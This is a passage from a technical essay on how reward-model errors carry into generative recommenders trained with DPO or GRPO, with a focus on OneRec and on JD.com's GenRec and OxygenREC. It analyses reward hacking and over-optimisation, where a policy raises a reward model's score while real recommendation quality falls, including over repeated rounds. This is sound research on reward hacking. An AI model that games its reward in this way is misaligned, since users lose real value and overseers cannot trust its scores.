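$$r(u,i)=m(i)+\varepsilon(u,i),$$

where $m(i)$ is the item's average score across many users' histories and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is how far this user's score lies above or below that average. A popular shampoo might have a high $m$ because the scorer rates it highly for nearly everyone. Beard oil might have a low $m$ but a large positive $\varepsilon$ for some users.

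The policy was a language model with half a billion parameters, first trained to predict the next item in Amazon users' histories. The researchers trained the scorer, a standard sequence model called SASRec, on the same histories and then froze it. They estimated each item's mean score from 4,000 histories and trained separate copies of the policy on the raw score, the mean alone, and the score minus the mean, which they call per-item centring. Another variant, per-item standardisation, also divides the result by the standard deviation of that item's scores across users.

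The tests covered 15,750 users and 7,819 items in Amazon's Beauty category, and 19,679 users and 10,052 items in Sports. The items had semantic identifiers, sequences of content-based codes like OneRec's. The table shows how many different items the policy ranked first for at least one user, and HR@10, the share of users whose real next item was in the top ten.

| Reward | Beauty: distinct top items | Beauty: HR@10 | Sports: distinct top items | Sports: HR@10 |
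|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | 1,317 | 0.0851 | 840 | 0.0473 |
| random numbers | 1,313 | 0.0849 | 840 | 0.0476 |
| raw score | 837 | 0.0843 | 169 | 0.0418 |
| item mean only | 32 | 0.0318 | 15 | 0.0306 |
| per-item centring | 1,830 | 0.0813 | 699 | 0.0433 |
| per-item standardisation | 1,915 | 0.0818 | 1,652 | 0.0464 |

On Beauty, training on the raw score cut the number of distinct top items by more than a third, while HR@10 hardly changed, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss. On Sports, the number fell by four fifths, and accuracy fell as well. Training on random rewards changed almost nothing, so the reinforcement learning itself did not cause these losses. After training on the item mean alone, nearly 20,000 Sports users had only 15 distinct top items among them.

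Users whose next item was moderately popular lost the most. On Sports, their HR@10 fell from 0.0123 to 0.0054 with the raw score but rose to 0.0149 with per-item standardisation.

The scorer's own rankings were much more varied than those of the policy trained on it. When SASRec ranked the catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different items first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports. Its HR@10 on Beauty was 0.0695, compared with 0.0130 when every user got the same ranking by item mean, so the user-specific part of its scores carried useful information. Inspecting the reward model's own rankings would therefore not have revealed the problem.

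A plausible explanation is that the item mean is easier for the policy to learn. A high mean pushes the policy towards the same item whatever the user's history, while the personal part requires a different change for each history. Another is that the policy learns only from candidates it generates itself, whereas SASRec could pick from the whole catalogue. Li and colleagues tested neither explanation, and they call the item mean a contributor to the collapse without estimating its share.

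A few items caused much of the loss of variety. Subtracting the excess mean from only the top 1 per cent of items, 79 on Beauty and 101 on Sports, recovered 27 to 44 per cent of the variety that full centring restored. These items made up 18 to 29 per cent of the candidates the policy generated during training. Penalising items for their popularity in the training data also helped, but less, giving 1,377 distinct top items on Beauty and 349 on Sports. Holding the policy ten times more tightly to its starting point made almost no difference.

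The researchers repeated the experiment with atomic identifiers, which give each item a single token of its own, and with four kinds of scorer. In all 16 combinations of scorer, dataset and identifier, the raw score produced fewer distinct top items than the starting policy, and both corrections produced more than the raw score. With atomic identifiers and the SASRec scorer, the number of distinct top items on Beauty fell from 857 to 544 under the raw score and recovered to 829 with centring. On Sports, it fell from 463 to 168 and recovered to 266. The number also fell and recovered on Beauty with two larger language models.

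### How much of the item mean is error?

Subtracting the item mean removes useful information along with the bias, because some products do suit nearly everyone. On Beauty with semantic identifiers, this centring lowered HR@10 from 0.0843 to 0.0813, a statistically significant loss in all three repeated runs. In the other three main settings, accuracy was higher with centring than with the raw score.

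Even the drop in accuracy on Beauty is hard to interpret, because HR@10 also has an exposure bias. It counts a recommendation as correct only if the user went on to choose that product, and users can choose only products they have come across. An obscure product that the user would have loved but never saw counts as a miss. Offline accuracy therefore favours popular items, and some of the apparent drop from centring may come from the metric.

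An item's mean score also isn't a direct measure of exposure bias. The logarithm of the number of times an item appeared in the data explained 38 per cent of the variation in mean scores on Beauty and 67 per cent on Sports. Amazon's review data do not record which products each user saw, so an item's popularity could reflect past exposure, real quality or both. Data from a system that showed users items at random could separate the effects of exposure and quality.

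### From single items to preference pairs

Li and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rather than on DPO pairs. For each user, GRPO generates a group of candidates (16 here), compares each candidate's reward with the group's average, and makes the policy more likely to generate those that scored above average. GRPO uses the size of every candidate's reward, whereas DPO uses only the order of two candidates.

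The source of the fault does carry over. For two candidates $i$ and $j$ for the same user,

$$r(u,i)-r(u,j)=\big[m(i)-m(j)\big]+\big[\varepsilon(u,i)-\varepsilon(u,j)\big].$$

The difference in item means still affects the comparison. If an item has a high enough mean, it will win pairs for many users, and DPO will raise its probability each time. Pairing the best candidate with the worst makes this more likely, since high-mean items will tend to rank near the top of the list and low-mean items near the bottom.

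The GRPO figures do not carry over to DPO, because centring affects a DPO pair only if it changes which candidate comes first or last. Its benefit could be smaller than under GRPO, or larger if it changes most of the pairs. OneRec's reward model also scores each session of five or ten videos as a whole, so individual videos have no scores to average. A developer could estimate a video's mean score by averaging over many sessions that contain it, but that estimate would also reflect the videos that usually appear alongside it.

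### Why standardising one user's candidates does not help

Standardising the scores for each user leaves the item-level bias in place. It subtracts the average score of that user's candidates and divides by the standard deviation of those scores, which is a different operation from per-item standardisation. The example below has three candidates for one user.

| | Shampoo | Beard oil | Hairbrush |
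|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score for this user | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Standardised over this user's candidates | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Item's mean over all users | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Centred by item | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Standardising for the user subtracts 7 from every score and divides by 1.63, so the order stays the same. Best-against-worst selection still pairs the shampoo with the hairbrush, and the DPO loss is identical. Centring by item subtracts a different number from each score, and the beard oil becomes the preferred candidate because it scored unusually high for this user, while the shampoo scores high for everyone.

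Li and colleagues tested per-user standardisation using a version from another recommender, HiLaR, that also cuts off extreme values. Compared with the raw score, it reduced the number of distinct top items from 837 to 699 on Beauty and increased it from 169 to 205 on Sports. With atomic identifiers, the counts stayed within 20 of the raw score's. These results are unsurprising because GRPO already standardises rewards within each user's group of candidates. The collapse still happened when the researchers removed that step from GRPO.

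*ReAlign* also standardises scores within each user's pool of candidate lists. This puts different users' scores on a common scale, which matters because *ReAlign*'s loss, unlike DPO's, uses the size of the gaps between scores. Yan and Li argue that standardising makes training robust to limited biases in the reward model, because the order of the lists stays the same as long as the gaps are large compared with the bias. The condition is correct, but standardising doesn't help meet it, because it divides the gaps and the bias by the same number. Leaving out standardisation lowered NDCG only from 0.8551 to 0.8527.

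### Unfamiliar outputs at JD.com

Two much larger recommenders from the Chinese online retailer JD.com also provide evidence. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one of them in *GenRec*. It generates products as sequences of codes and is trained with GRPO on a reward model's scores. They found that the policy could get a fair score for valid products unrelated to the user's interests. They added a relevance gate, which sets the reward to zero unless a separate relevance score passes a threshold. They also give any product the user actually clicked or ordered the highest reward in its group, so the reward model can't push it down by underestimating it.

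The table shows the results with and without the gate. GRPO-SR is GRPO with an added term that keeps the policy close to users' real clicks and orders.

| Training | HR@50 | Reward model's score for the top product | Invalid codes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.7192 | 0.1027 | 4.96 |
| GRPO without the gate | 0.6975 | 0.1045 | 1.75 |
| GRPO with the gate | 0.7248 | 0.1177 | 6.03 |
| GRPO-SR without the gate | 0.7016 | 0.1067 | 1.96 |
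| GRPO-SR with the gate | 0.7438 | 0.1212 | 2.68 |

Without the gate, the reward rose slightly and accuracy fell. Zou and colleagues call this a clear sign of reward hacking. They argue that the policy learned to produce real products, because the reward model needs a valid code to score, but neglected whether those products suited the user. However, a policy that was exploiting the reward model should score higher on it than a policy restricted by a gate, and here the gated policies scored higher. The gate may have helped training for some reason other than preventing reward hacking. The ungated policies' rewards also differ only slightly from the starting policy's, and the researchers do not report how much results vary between runs.

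In a month of live tests, the fully trained version increased clicks by 9.5 per cent over JD.com's existing system, compared with 8.5 per cent for the starting policy. No live test ran without the gate, so these figures don't isolate its effect.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OxygenREC-v2*, go further and drop the reward model. They argue that a ranking model trained on logs gives unreliable scores to outputs unlike those in its training data, and that the policy can then raise its score without recommending anything better. They do not measure the scoring errors directly, but support their argument by comparing OxygenREC-v2 with a version trained on a ranking model's rewards. That version put the user's real item first more often than the starting policy did (5.54 per cent of the time against 4.62) but included it in the top 512 slightly less often (43.09 per cent against 43.24). OxygenREC-v2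 reached 5.64 and 44.14 per cent on the two measures.

Much of that advantage does not come from the reward. OxygenREC-v2 also trains the policy with a label showing whether each target was a click, an addition to the basket or an order. With ordinary supervised training and none of the new reward terms, it already reached 5.52 and 43.65 per cent, which accounts for just over half of its lead over the reward-model version in the top 512. Most of the live tests also evaluated the changes to the earlier training stage. The one test of the new reward stage found 4.25 per cent more sales by value, barely significant at $p=0.048$, and no significant change in the rate at which users went on to buy.

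Tang and colleagues reward the policy for generating codes that match the products a user went on to click, add to the basket or order, rather than for predicted responses. They also train it to imitate a copy of itself that can see some of the user's later choices. This removes the reward model's errors about unfamiliar products, but users still made those choices from the products JD.com's earlier systems showed them. A product that the user would have bought but never saw earns reward only for codes it shares with the logged product.

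## How the training loss turns the scores into an objective

The reward model's errors reach the policy through the training loss. The DPO loss uses only the order of two candidates, but under ideal conditions DPO recovers the scores from the labels and trains the policy to maximise them, including any errors they contain.

### What DPO maximises

Suppose the developers draw each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the reward model's scores. Candidate $y_1$ then beats $y_2$ with probability $p=\sigma(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)$. Write $d=\beta\log\rho(y_1)-\beta\log\rho(y_2)$ for the quantity that DPO adjusts. The average loss on this pair is

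$$-\,p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

Its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-p$, so the loss is lowest when $d=\hat r_1-\hat r_2$. If the pairs cover all of a user's candidates, and the policy is flexible enough to satisfy all of these equations at once, then $\beta\log\rho(y)$ must equal each candidate's score minus a constant that is the same for all of them. Rearranging gives the optimal policy:

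$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues worked in the other direction. They started from the usual reinforcement learning goal of maximising the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The formula above is the solution to that problem, and they derived the DPO loss from it.

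Now let $b=\hat r-v$ be the reward model's total error, the sum of simulator bias and label bias. The quantity that training maximises is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[b]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The bias $b$ has the same weight as the true value, even though nobody specified it as a goal. The resulting policy is the one the developers wanted, except that each candidate's probability is multiplied by $\exp(b/\beta)$ and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

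For example, suppose two videos are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model over-scores one of them by 0.5. The labels favour that video only 62 per cent of the time, but after training the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 with $\beta=0.5$ and 148 to 1 with $\beta=0.1$. If the other video is instead better by 0.3, the intended policy at $\beta=0.1$ would favour the better video by 20 to 1, but the trained policy favours the worse one by 7 to 1. The effect of the bias depends only on the ratio $b/\beta$, so whether 0.1 is a small $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores.

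A larger $\beta$ reduces the effects of error and real quality in the same proportion. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that quality and error are independent and normally distributed across the reference model's output, with standard deviations $q$ and $e$. Training then raises average quality by $q^2/\beta$ and average error by $e^2/\beta$. For any $\beta$, error therefore accounts for $e^2/(q^2+e^2)$ of the increase in score, the same fraction as in best-against-worst selection.

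In this simple case, the policy still improves. Rare, large errors are more dangerous because the factor is exponential. If all the candidates are equally good, but the reward model over-scores one in 10,000 of them by one point, those candidates make up 69 per cent of the policy's output at $\beta=0.1$ and less than 0.1 per cent at $\beta=0.5$.

### Which errors cancel

Overestimating all of one user's candidates by the same amount does not change the labels, as explained in the first section. It also does not change the optimal policy, because the same extra factor multiplies every candidate's numerator and $Z(x)$, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any error that depends only on the prompt, which in a recommender is the user.

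An error tied to a type of item doesn't cancel out. Suppose the reward model over-scores long documentaries by 0.5 and scores everything else correctly. Suppose also that these documentaries make up 2 per cent of the reference model's output for a user who would value them no more than other videos. With $\beta=0.5$, their share rises to 5 per cent, and with $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 75 per cent. The same happens for every other user with the same error. Any errors in the item averages from the previous section are of this kind.

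For the error to cancel, it must also be exactly the same for all of the user's candidates. If the reward model overestimates a heavy viewer's watch time by 20 per cent, the error is larger for long sessions than for short ones, so the errors in a pair don't fully cancel.

### When the higher score always wins

OneRec always labels the highest-scoring session the winner, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win is certain only if the lead is infinite. The DPO loss on such a pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$, which is 0.049 at $d=3$ and 0.0025 at $d=6$. It keeps falling as $d$ grows, so no finite $d$ minimizes it.

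*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness of DPO when one candidate always beats another. The optimal policy then gives the loser zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$, which is meant to keep the policy near the reference model. The paper points out that this can also happen by accident with human labels. If 80 per cent of people prefer an answer, but the dataset contains only one or two judgements of it, the preference can easily look unanimous. Collecting more human judgements would correct this, but scoring the pair again with the same reward model would not, because its verdict never changes.

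In the two-video example, the over-scored video now wins every comparison even if the error is only 0.001, and the DPO loss doesn't limit how high its odds can rise. But a large error has no effect if it leaves the same two candidates ranked highest and lowest.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study the case in which each output appears in only one pair and the policy can set each probability separately. They show that $\beta$ can then slow the policy's drift but cannot change where it ends up. The loss is at its minimum whenever every rejected output has zero probability and every preferred output has some, however little, so nearly all of the probability can go to outputs that appear in no pair.

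This could easily happen with OneRec's pairs, which use only 2 of each user's 128 candidates. Real policies share parameters across users and outputs, which may help or hurt. Fisch and colleagues analyse a very simple policy that ignores word order, and find that DPO moves probability from the preferred output to one that repeats whatever most distinguished the preferred output from the rejected one. If the preferred session were "pasta, pasta, documentary" and the rejected one "pasta, pasta, football", DPO would move probability to "documentary, documentary, documentary". A real recommender is far more complex, but the example shows how an error in one video of a session could spread to the others.

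### What limits the policy in practice

The DPO loss has no natural stopping point here, so how strongly the policy favours the over-scored video depends partly on the learning rate and the number of training steps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit this kind of overfitting.

The other is the next-token loss that OneRec adds to the DPO loss. It trains the policy to reproduce good sessions from the logs, so it pulls back towards videos that people really watched. A simplified case shows how the two balance. Suppose that two videos are equally common in the logs and equally likely under the reference model, and that the reward model always marks the first one preferred. If every training sample uses both losses, with weight $\lambda$ on the DPO loss, the combined loss is lowest at these odds in favour of the first video:

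| Weight $\lambda$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 14 to 1 | 85 to 1 |
| 100 | 6 trillion to 1 | 9,800 to 1 |

The result depends heavily on $\lambda$. A larger $\beta$ usually makes the policy favour the first video less, but in the first two rows it does the opposite, because $\beta$ also multiplies the size of each DPO update. OneRec applies the DPO loss to only 1 per cent of samples, so a $\lambda$ of 100 in OneRec corresponds roughly to 1 in this table. Deng and colleagues list neither $\lambda$ nor $\beta$ among their training settings, so outsiders can't calculate how strongly the reward model influences OneRec's policy. The reference model also changes after each round, which lets the policy drift further.

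Many language-model developers add a similar term, but theirs usually raises the probability of the preferred answer in the pair. In synthetic pairs, the reward model chose that answer, so the term keeps the output fluent but doesn't counteract the bias. OneRec's next-token loss uses real sessions instead, so it can partly counteract errors that aren't also in the logs. But those sessions include only items that earlier recommenders showed.

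### The squeezing effect

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred candidate as well as the rejected one. Suppose both start at 10 per cent, and training lowers the preferred candidate to 5 per cent and the rejected one to 1 per cent. The preferred candidate is now five times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to outputs outside the pair.

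Lowering the probability of one option tends to concentrate probability on the option that was already most likely, which researchers call the squeezing effect. It happens because of the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities. When a training step lowers one option, it raises the raw output of every other option in proportion to that option's current probability. For example, if four options have probabilities of 70, 20, 5 and 5 per cent and training pushes down the last one, one large step changes them to about 82, 14, 3 and 1 per cent. The second and third options become less likely even though training didn't target them.

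The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a severe case in a later version of OneRec, which generates single videos and trains with a variant of GRPO rather than DPO. Each of a video's three codes has 8,192 possible values in the standard configuration. That gives about 550 billion possible sequences for a catalogue of billions of videos, so most sequences are invalid, meaning they correspond to no video. Before reinforcement learning, the policy generated mostly valid sequences, but afterwards more than half were invalid. The OneRec team attributes this to the squeezing effect. They say training against below-average videos lowered the probability of many other valid codes until they were about as unlikely as invalid ones.

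The team had dropped the usual KL penalty because they expected the supervised training running alongside to keep the policy stable, but that training evidently didn't keep the codes valid.

To fix this, the team added a format reward. For each user, the software picks 5 of 128 generated sequences and rewards the valid ones, but ignores the invalid ones because penalizing them could cause more squeezing. When the team picked the five most probable sequences, all five were soon valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When the team picked five at random, overall validity rose steadily to 95 per cent. In live use, the format reward increased watch time by 0.30 per cent and time in the app by 0.13 per cent.

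This reward depends only on whether a video exists, so it doesn't correct the reward model's preference for one real video over another. It may increase that preference's effect on the policy by removing wasted outputs.

Squeezing this severe isn't inevitable. JD.com's GenRec produced fewer invalid codes after GRPO without the relevance gate. DPO should also be less prone to squeezing than GRPO because each update raises one candidate and lowers another with equal weight. When the two candidates have the same opening and then differ in one code, their effects on all the other options for that code cancel. After that point, their later codes come from separate probability distributions and the effects no longer cancel. OneRec's fall below 50 per cent suggests that DPO could have the same problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem would be.

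In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with several preference losses. Neither a higher probability for preferred answers nor a wider gap between preferred and rejected ones reliably improved the win rate, as judged by a reward model, and very wide gaps sometimes lowered it. Somewhat lower probabilities for the preferred answers tended to make the output more varied, so some loss of probability can be useful.

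### Losses designed for random mistakes

Several versions of DPO are meant to withstand wrong labels. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, assumes that each label has a probability $\epsilon$ of being reversed. Write $\ell(d)=-\log\sigma(d)$ for the ordinary loss on a pair. The cDPO loss mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(d)+\epsilon\,\ell(-d).$$

Robust DPO, or rDPO, makes the same assumption but subtracts the opposite loss:

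$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(d)-\epsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

If the reversals are random and $\epsilon$ is correct, the average rDPO loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. For example, suppose 70 per cent of people prefer answer A, and someone reverses 10 per cent of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A falls to 66 per cent, and rDPO restores it to 70. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which introduced the method, reports significantly higher win rates for rDPO than for DPO or cDPO, including in a test with Llama-2-7B.

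A consistent bias breaks rDPO's assumption that label errors are random. For the two equally good videos in the earlier example, an unbiased judge would choose each one half the time, but the reward model's error raises the first one's share of the labels to 62 per cent. With $\epsilon=0.1$, rDPO treats this as a stronger preference diluted by random mistakes and adjusts it up to 65 per cent, which makes the bias worse.

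The table shows the best odds under each loss for these two videos, where the correct odds are 1 to 1. It uses $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and includes two more methods, IPO and distillation, which the rest of the section explains.

| Loss | Labels drawn from the scores | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 148 to 1 | no limit |
| cDPO | 53 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| rDPO | 559 to 1 | no limit |
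| IPO, with $\tau=0.1$ | 3.4 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| Distillation | 148 to 1 | 148 to 1 |

When labels are drawn at random, the cDPO loss reduces the effect of the error, but it would weaken a real preference of the same size just as much. When the response with the higher score is always labeled as preferred, the loss has a finite optimum, but at 3.5 billion to 1 it is too high to act as a limit in practice.

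*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also targets reversed labels, by adding a parameter that changes how much each pair counts. Reweighting can help when a few bad pairs conflict with many good ones, but pairs that all overrate documentaries don't conflict with one another. Correcting this bias would require a different error rate for pairs in which a documentary wins, and estimating that rate requires real responses to documentaries.

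Deng and colleagues tried several of these losses in OneRec. The average predicted watch-time score was 0.0991 without preference training, 0.1014 with DPO, 0.1005 with rDPO, 0.0993 with cDPO and 0.0979 with IPO. These differences are small compared with the reported spreads of 0.003 to 0.010. The reward model also produced these scores, so a loss could score lower because it resisted the model's bias.

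### A limit on the odds

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, is the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose. DPO keeps increasing the gap between two candidates, while IPO gives it a fixed target. In the form used by *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\Big(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right],$$

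where $\tau$ controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. With $\tau=0.1$, the target is 5, which corresponds to odds of 148 to 1 for two candidates that started out equally likely. Going past the target increases the loss.

When the pairs cover all the candidates, the optimal policy has the same form as before, but a win rate replaces the score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(w(x,y)/\tau\big).$$

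Here $w(x,y)$ is the probability that the candidate beats a randomly drawn one. Since it lies between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two candidates by at most a factor of $\exp(1/\tau)$, which is about 7 with $\tau=0.5$ and about 22,000 with $\tau=0.1$. A documentary over-scored by 100 points gains no more than one over-scored by just enough to win every comparison.

This protects against extreme errors but doesn't change the direction of the bias. It also does little for pairs with similar scores. If the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, a lead of 0.01 produces the same target as a lead of 3.

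The protection also depends on which pairs are in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) considers a case with three candidates where the data compare only the first two. IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the policy can lower both and give almost all of its probability to the third. The KL divergence from the reference model can then grow without limit. OneRec's one pair per user would also leave the other candidates unconstrained.

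Fisch and colleagues point out that, under IPO, adding evidence for a preference can weaken it. If the data show that C beats B and B beats A, adding a pair in which C beats A reduces the gap between C and A by a third, because the new pair has the same target gap as the other two.

### Training on the size of the score gap

Synthetic pairs have an advantage that human labels lack, because the reward model has already produced a number for each candidate. Reward-model distillation trains the policy on those numbers directly. Fisch and colleagues use the loss

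$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\rho(y_1)+\beta\log\rho(y_2)\Big)^2\right].$$

A lead of 0.01 now requires a tiny change in the policy, and a lead of 3 requires a large one. The loss has a finite optimum, and $\beta$ again controls its strength. OneRec could use this loss without any extra scoring, since its reward model already scores all 128 sessions, which make 8,128 possible pairs per user. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that two other groups independently arrived at the same squared loss.

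If the pairs cover all possible outputs, the optimal policy is provably the one at the start of this section, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. Distillation therefore fixes the runaway odds but reproduces the reward model's bias exactly. In the two-video example, the odds return to 148 to 1.

One proposal for reducing the bias itself is to use several reward models. The policy is trained to beat the reference model even according to the least favourable of them. In practice, training matches the policy to whichever reward model it already fits best and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

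The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model labelled all the pairs and later judged the results. They chose training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20 to 80 per cent. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets in which this percentage differed.

When the training data favoured longer summaries half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When it favoured them more than 60 per cent of the time, distilling a single reward model did best. The ensemble often worked by matching the policy to a reward model whose length bias was the opposite of the training set's. On separate helpfulness data without a deliberate skew, the ensemble did only slightly better than DPO, winning 49.7 per cent of direct comparisons and losing 46.9 per cent.

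These results are weaker evidence for synthetic pairs than they first appear. The researchers skewed which pairs went into the training set, but every label still agreed with the oracle that judged the results. A reward model that overrates documentaries produces wrong labels, and distilling that model would pass the error on.

The ensemble could help with wrong labels if at least one of its members were free of the error, but building such a member requires some idea of what the error is. The researchers knew that length was the problem and built reward models that responded to it differently. They saw no gain when they instead used versions of one reward model saved at different points in training. Making the ensemble very diverse wouldn't solve the problem either, because some member would give a low score to almost any change, and the policy would hardly move from the reference model.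 At Kuaishou, five reward models trained on the same logs would all lack evidence about videos earlier recommenders never showed, so even the lowest of their five scores could be too high.

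## What repeated rounds and self-scored tests do to the error

Each round of OneRec's preference training uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, so keeping the policy close to the reference limits how far the policy moves in one round but not across rounds. The published algorithm never updates the reward model, so the same reward-model errors push the policy in the same direction every round.

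### How the error adds up

Under the ideal conditions of the previous section, one round multiplies each candidate's probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ and rescales. A second round that starts from the result multiplies by the same factor again. After $T$ rounds,

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)=\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,v}{\beta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,b}{\beta}\Big).$$

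Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive this result for image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, and *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives it for DPO. Three rounds at a given $\beta$ have the same effect as one round at a third of that $\beta$.

In the earlier example, the reward model over-scores one of two equally good videos by 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds in that video's favour are 2.7 to 1 after one round, 7.4 to 1 after two and 20 to 1 after three. With $\beta=0.1$, they are 148 to 1 after one round and about 3.3 million to 1 after three.

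The formula assumes that the reward model stays the same and that every round reaches its exact optimum. For DPO, it also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities and that the pairs cover all the candidates. OneRec meets neither of the DPO conditions, so the formula predicts the direction of its drift better than the size. Errors shared by all of a user's candidates still cancel in every round. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) confirms this for exact updates.

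Real quality accumulates at the same rate as error, which is why developers repeat the rounds at all. Rare, large errors can eventually overtake it. Suppose 10 per cent of the videos a policy generates for a user are worth 1 point and the rest are worth nothing. The reward model scores them all correctly except for one worthless video in 1,000, which it scores at 1.5. With $\beta=0.5$, the rounds go as follows:

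| Rounds | Good videos (%) | Overrated videos (%) | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 44.6 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 81.8 | 16.4 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 35.2 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 40.2 | 59.7 | 1.30 | 0.40 |

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that the average score grows at a rate equal to the variance of the scores in the policy's current output. Variance is never negative, so the average score cannot fall. The real value changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score, so it falls when that covariance is negative. By the third round, nearly all the remaining videos are either good or overrated, and the overrated ones score higher, so further training makes the recommendations worse.

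Over-optimisation is common in language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which a fixed reward model's score almost always keeps improving, while quality as people would judge it improves for a while and then often declines.

### What holds the policy back

One remedy is to pull the policy part of the way back to its starting point in every round. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) analyses a rule of this kind. Simplified to a fixed score, and with $w$ for the strength of the pull, it becomes

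$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_0^{\,w}\,\pi_t^{\,1-w}\,\exp(\hat r/\beta).$$

The exponent then levels off at $\hat r/(w\beta)$ instead of growing with every round. In the two-video example with $\beta=0.5$, the odds never exceed 7.4 to 1 with $w=0.5$, or 148 to 1 with $w=0.2$.

OneRec relies instead on its next-token loss. The previous section's example can be extended to several rounds, again with two videos equally common in the logs and a reward model that always prefers the first. Write $p$ for the first video's share of the policy's output. The next-token loss pulls the log-odds back with a force of $p-\tfrac12$. Once the policy stops changing between rounds, the DPO loss pushes with a force of $\lambda\beta/2$. The two are equal at odds of

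$$\frac{1+\lambda\beta}{1-\lambda\beta}\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the odds are 2.3 to 1 after one round and 2.8 to 1 after two, and they approach 3 to 1. So training on real sessions can stop the drift. But the odds grow without limit if $\lambda\beta$ is 1 or more. With $\lambda=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, they go from 14 to 1 to 38 to 1 to 68 to 1 in three rounds and keep rising. In OneRec, the effective $\lambda$ is about a hundredth of its nominal value, as explained earlier, which makes a limit more likely.

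The calculation also assumes that the logs stay the same, but a deployed recommender adds its own sessions to them. By June 2025, according to the *OneRec Technical Report*, OneRec was handling about a quarter of the requests on Kuaishou's main apps. It was training continuously on live data, after dropping the half of the sessions with the shortest play times. That version no longer used DPO, but the simple model illustrates what such a loop can do. If users like both videos equally, the limit rises from 3:1 to 5:1 when a quarter of the logged sessions come from the policy, and there is no limit when half of them do.

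When the overrated video is actually worse, users swipe it away. Those sessions tend to have short play times, so the filter removes many of them, and the remaining logs correct the reward model's error. The loop is most dangerous for errors that users' behaviour does not reveal, such as a preference for one of two equally watchable kinds of video.

Theoretical work on generative models that train on their own output reaches similar conclusions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining on outputs selected by a reward model maximises the expected reward. Its experiments, some of them on small photographs, show that this amplifies the reward model's biases. Including some real data in each round stabilises the loop. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) notes that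 the reward still ends up higher than in the real data, so the mixture limits the drift without removing it. These results do not transfer directly to OneRec because, as *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) notes, the earlier theory had not established convergence for systems that also hold the model near a reference.

### Continuing from the last policy or starting again

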